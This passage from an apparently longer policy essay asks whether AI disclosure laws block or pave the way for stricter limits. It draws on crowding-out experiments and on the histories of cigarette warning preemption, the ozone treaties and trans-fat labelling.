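Part of the team later argued, in Hagmann, Liao and colleagues' *Costly Distractions*, that individual and systemic solutions compete for limited attention, so a voter who is thinking about recycling has less attention for a carbon tax.

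*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect in Iran and Australia and did not find it. The first experiment had 303 Iranian and 308 Australian participants. The second, with more than 600 Australian adults, was designed to make the effect as likely as possible to appear, by showing some people only eight individual energy-saving measures. Support for government policies did not fall. The paper also reviews earlier studies, some of which found the effect and some of which did not. In one, recalling past green behaviour first lowered support for a carbon tax, then raised it once people reflected on how that behaviour fitted their values.

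This is not quite a failed replication of the nudge experiments, because Ghasemi and colleagues mostly showed people lifestyle changes. Those are a poor substitute for a law, whereas a government nudge is a policy that could be adopted instead of one.

Company action could also increase support for a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) contrasts this possibility with the crowding-out theory, using examples such as cage-free eggs. If most farms have already changed, a law requiring the change might look cheap. But one paper listed under *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, a Swiss project in NRP 73, reports that voluntary initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate companies' behaviour abroad.

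Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, asked what happens when somebody exposes a company's promises as hollow. The theory behind the experiment fits in one line:

R = R(P(L), M(L))

When companies seem to be doing more already, one more step of regulation would do less good and any further action would cost more, so public demand for that step falls. An exposé should make companies seem to be doing less and bring demand back.

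In an experiment on plastic waste and car emissions, Kolcava gave 2,112 Swiss adults one of three texts: a neutral one, one about companies' voluntary efforts, or one that described those efforts and then accused the companies of greenwashing (making a business look greener than it is). Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered people's rating of the voluntary measures by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. But it did not significantly raise support for either compulsory reporting or strict rules.

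That complicates the view that disclosure leads to limits, which relies partly on broken promises creating demand for them. The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI could convince people that the company is unreliable without making them want a ban.

The experiment also fits poorly with the lock-in view, because praise for voluntary efforts did not significantly reduce overall support for regulation in either industry. Support did fall among left-leaning or environmentally minded people, who are the most likely to campaign for a strict law.

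For AI, the closest evidence is a survey experiment in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which measured what people want but didn't test whether one policy displaces another. On average, respondents preferred government authority to private authority, safety to innovation, and international rules to national ones, though Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms. Respondents who knew more about AI supported regulation more, so informed voters may be harder to satisfy with a company's own safety plan.

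Crowding-out seems to happen in some settings but not all, and it doesn't look hard to counter. The experiments also leave out the mechanism that lawyers worry about most, a clause in the first law that makes the second one illegal. The best evidence on that mechanism is the history of cigarettes.

### Cigarettes: a warning that blocked other rules

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, quickly issued a rule requiring packets and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer and other diseases. Before the rule took effect, Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act in July 1965, which instead required each packet to carry a milder warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health".

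No federal agency, state or city could require any other health statement on the packet. Until July 1969, none could require a health statement in advertisements either. The act's stated purposes include informing the public and avoiding "confusing cigarette labeling and advertising regulations" (GPO, 2010). Supporters of a single national AI law now make much the same complaint about differing state rules.

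This is unusually good evidence of blocking because the disclosure law replaced an existing, stricter rule. For New York's AI law, we can only guess what the alternative would have been.

As the July 1969 expiry date approached, the Federal Communications Commission proposed banning cigarette advertisements on radio and television, and the FTC again prepared a stronger warning. Congress then passed a second act, which the president signed in April 1970. It banned broadcast advertising from January 1971 and strengthened the warning label. A hard limit on advertising therefore became law within five years of the disclosure law.

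In return, the tobacco companies got broader protection from state rules. The 1965 act had stopped states from requiring statements in advertising, according to the notes at CustomsMobile. The new clause, quoted in OpenJurist's *15 USC 1334*, barred any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" in the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes, and unlike the earlier one, it had no expiry date.

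The Supreme Court interpreted the two clauses in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a case that Rose Cipollone, who had lung cancer after smoking for about four decades, and her husband had brought against the manufacturers in 1983. The Court held that the 1965 clause did not block claims for damages, because it only stopped officials from requiring other warnings. A plurality of the justices read the 1970 clause's wider phrase, "requirement or prohibition," to include duties that come from court judgments, so smokers could no longer argue that advertisements after 1969 should have carried better warnings. They could still sue for fraud or for breaking an express promise. The change of a few words in 1970 had removed much of the companies' liability, though the Court did not confirm this until 22 years later.

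The Court went further in two later decisions. In 2000 it ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over tobacco, although nicotine seemed to fit the legal definition of a drug. One of its main reasons was that Congress had created a separate system for tobacco by passing six laws since 1965, mostly about labels and advertising. The Court thus treated disclosure laws as evidence that a stricter regulator had no authority, even though none of them mentioned the FDA. In 2001 it relied on the 1970 clause to strike down Massachusetts's ban on outdoor cigarette advertising near schools.

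Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco products in 2009, 44 years after the first label, but even then did not let the agency ban cigarettes outright. The current text at GovInfo makes an exception for warnings the government requires under the 2009 law.

Preemption is only part of the explanation. The companies were rich and had strong support in Congress, and they would have fought limits on the product with or without a label. The first law also pushed regulation into the areas it had left open to the states, which raised tobacco taxes and banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 21% in 2009.

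### Ozone: a research treaty that led to cuts

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Disclosure came first internationally, but not in the United States, which banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

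The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to research, monitoring and sharing information. It set no limit on CFCs because governments could not agree on one. The United States and its allies wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, as they had already done at home, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity like the one it already had. Each side proposed the rule that would require the least change from it, much as American legislators later wrote AI laws around what companies already did.

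Yet the convention set out a procedure for adding protocols, and its second article preserved each country's right to adopt stricter domestic measures. Governments also agreed to keep negotiating, with the aim of adopting a protocol in 1987.

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention was adopted, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third. Nobody had predicted a hole of that size. In September 1987, before the convention had come into force, about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20%, and finally by 50% by the end of the 1990s.

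Countries signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Industry opposition had also weakened by then. In 1986 the main American trade group accepted the idea of an international limit, and DuPont, the largest producer, said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Some uses, such as spray cans, already had alternatives. The treaty helped create substitutes for refrigeration and electronics.

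Negotiators needed a way to add up different chemicals, so they gave each an ozone-depleting potential, meaning the damage per tonne compared with CFC-11. A country's total is

total = Σ (tonnes × ozone-depleting potential)

CFC-113, for example, has a value of 0.8. These values were estimates, but they were good enough to write into a treaty. A country using 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 would score 1,000 × 1 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400. To halve its score, it would have to reach 700 and could choose which chemical to cut.

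### Trans fats: a label that made a ban cheaper

Trans fats come mainly from partially hydrogenated oils, which food companies used because they were cheap and kept well. By the early 1990s, feeding studies had shown that these fats worsen blood cholesterol. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, asked the FDA in 1994 to require food labels to list trans fat. The agency issued a labeling rule in 2003, and it took effect in 2006.

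Food companies changed their recipes, partly because they could label a product as having zero trans fat if it contained less than half a gram per serving. The FDA estimated that average American intake fell 78%, from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012. This was a large effect for a disclosure rule, and it came from a number shoppers could compare between packets.

The trans fat label did not cover restaurants. New York City first asked them to stop using trans fats, and found that about as many restaurants still used them a year later. In December 2006 it then banned nearly all trans fats in restaurants. Federal law stopped states from writing their own nutrition labels for packaged food, but it did not stop a city from restricting an ingredient. California followed with a state law in 2008.

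In 2015 the FDA withdrew the "generally recognised as safe" status of partially hydrogenated oils. American law requires approval for food additives unless qualified experts generally agree that they are safe, and companies had used these oils under that exception. The agency therefore only had to find that experts no longer agreed the oils were safe, not prove how many people they killed. Most companies had until June 2018 to comply.

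Campaigners had to push throughout the twelve years between the labelling rule and the FDA's decision. The consumer group petitioned again in 2004, and Fred Kummerow, a scientist who had studied the fats since the 1950s, petitioned in 2009 and sued the agency in 2013. By then most of the industry had switched, so it had less reason to fight.

### What separates the three cases?

| | Cigarettes | Ozone | Trans fats |
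|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | Warning on packets, 1965 | Convention on research and information, 1985 | Amount on food labels, 2003 |
| Later limit | Broadcast advertising ban, 1970; federal control of the product, 2009 | Cuts in CFCs, 1987 | Loss of "safe" status, 2015 |
| Years between | 5 for advertising, 44 for the product | 2.5 | 12 |
| Who pushed for the limit | Health groups and federal agencies | The US, Canadian and Nordic governments, the UN's environment programme and scientists | A consumer group, New York City and a veteran researcher |
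| Did substitutes exist? | None that kept the business and removed the harm | Some, with others in development | Yes, other oils and fats |
| Could people measure the harm? | Yes, in deaths and disease | Partly: damage per tonne, but not yet the cause of the hole | Yes, through cholesterol and heart disease |
| Did the first rule bar stricter ones? | Yes, on labels and advertising | No, it expressly allowed them | Only on state labels, not on ingredients |

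Stronger evidence of harm did not always lead to faster limits. The evidence against cigarettes in 1965 was stronger than the evidence against CFCs in 1987, but limits on cigarettes took far longer. Governors who rejected bans on dangerous AI models cited missing evidence or vague standards, but the cigarette case suggests that better evidence would not have been enough.

The availability of substitutes fits the pattern better. DuPont could sell other chemicals and food companies could buy other oils, but cigarette companies had nothing comparable to sell. The first law's effect on later rules also fits, as does a third condition, whether a legal way to impose the limit already existed. The Vienna Convention had a procedure for adopting protocols, and the FDA had power over food ingredients, but the Supreme Court found that the FDA had no such power over tobacco.

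These conditions occur together in all three cases, so we can't tell which one mattered. The cases also get chosen because they are famous, and many other disclosure rules have not led to limits. American food labels have had to show calories since 1994, but no federal cap on calories followed because hardly anyone wanted one.

The UN's 1992 climate convention had a similar design to the ozone treaty, with research and reporting first and protocols later. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol then set binding emissions targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it, and global emissions kept rising. Fossil fuels were much harder to replace than the CFCs in spray cans, and a treaty that leaves room for later limits can't supply the substitutes needed to meet them.

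### How much carries over to AI?

The legal lessons carry over most easily, because they depend on how legislators write a statute and not on the product. The 1965 clause on advertising expired, so Congress had to return to the subject, while the permanent clause of 1970 was still blocking state rules three decades later. The expiry date of a federal AI preemption proposal therefore matters as well as its scope. The FDA's defeat in 2000 points to a less obvious risk, that a court could treat a narrow AI disclosure law as a sign that Congress did not want agencies to use broader powers they already had. Drafters can reduce that risk with a sentence like the one in the Vienna Convention.

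Whether AI has substitutes depends on the limit. If a red line covered only help with biological weapons, a company could try to remove that knowledge and sell a model that still wrote software and answered most questions. Some biology customers would lose out, but the company would be closer to a food company changing its oil. A low compute cap or a strict ban on models capable of AI research would hit every frontier developer's main product, so in terms of substitutes, those limits look more like limits on cigarettes.

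The comparison with ozone is weakest on measurement. Regulators can count FLOP as they could count tonnes of CFCs, but a tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage whenever it is released, while a given amount of training compute produces more capability every year. The state laws also don't produce a figure like the one on a food packet. Safety frameworks differ in their tests and thresholds, so the laws give developers less incentive to compete on safety than the trans-fat label gave food companies.

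AI may differ most from these fields in how fast the technology changes. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as MIRI assumes, it would fall about 16-fold in the two and a half years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Over the 12 years it took to go from labeling trans fats to limiting them, it would fall about 530,000-fold. No trend is likely to hold that long, but a legislature that took 12 years to set limits would end up regulating a different technology.

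The Montreal Protocol could partly adapt to changing evidence. Its members could tighten the cuts on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, if that majority also accounted for at least half of members' total consumption, and the change bound everyone without new ratification. By 1990 they had turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, either the United States or China could veto a lasting reduction in the compute cap. The ozone rule worked among countries that mostly wanted the same outcome and could see substitutes arriving. Two rivals that each feared falling behind in AI would probably not accept a rule that let other countries outvote them.
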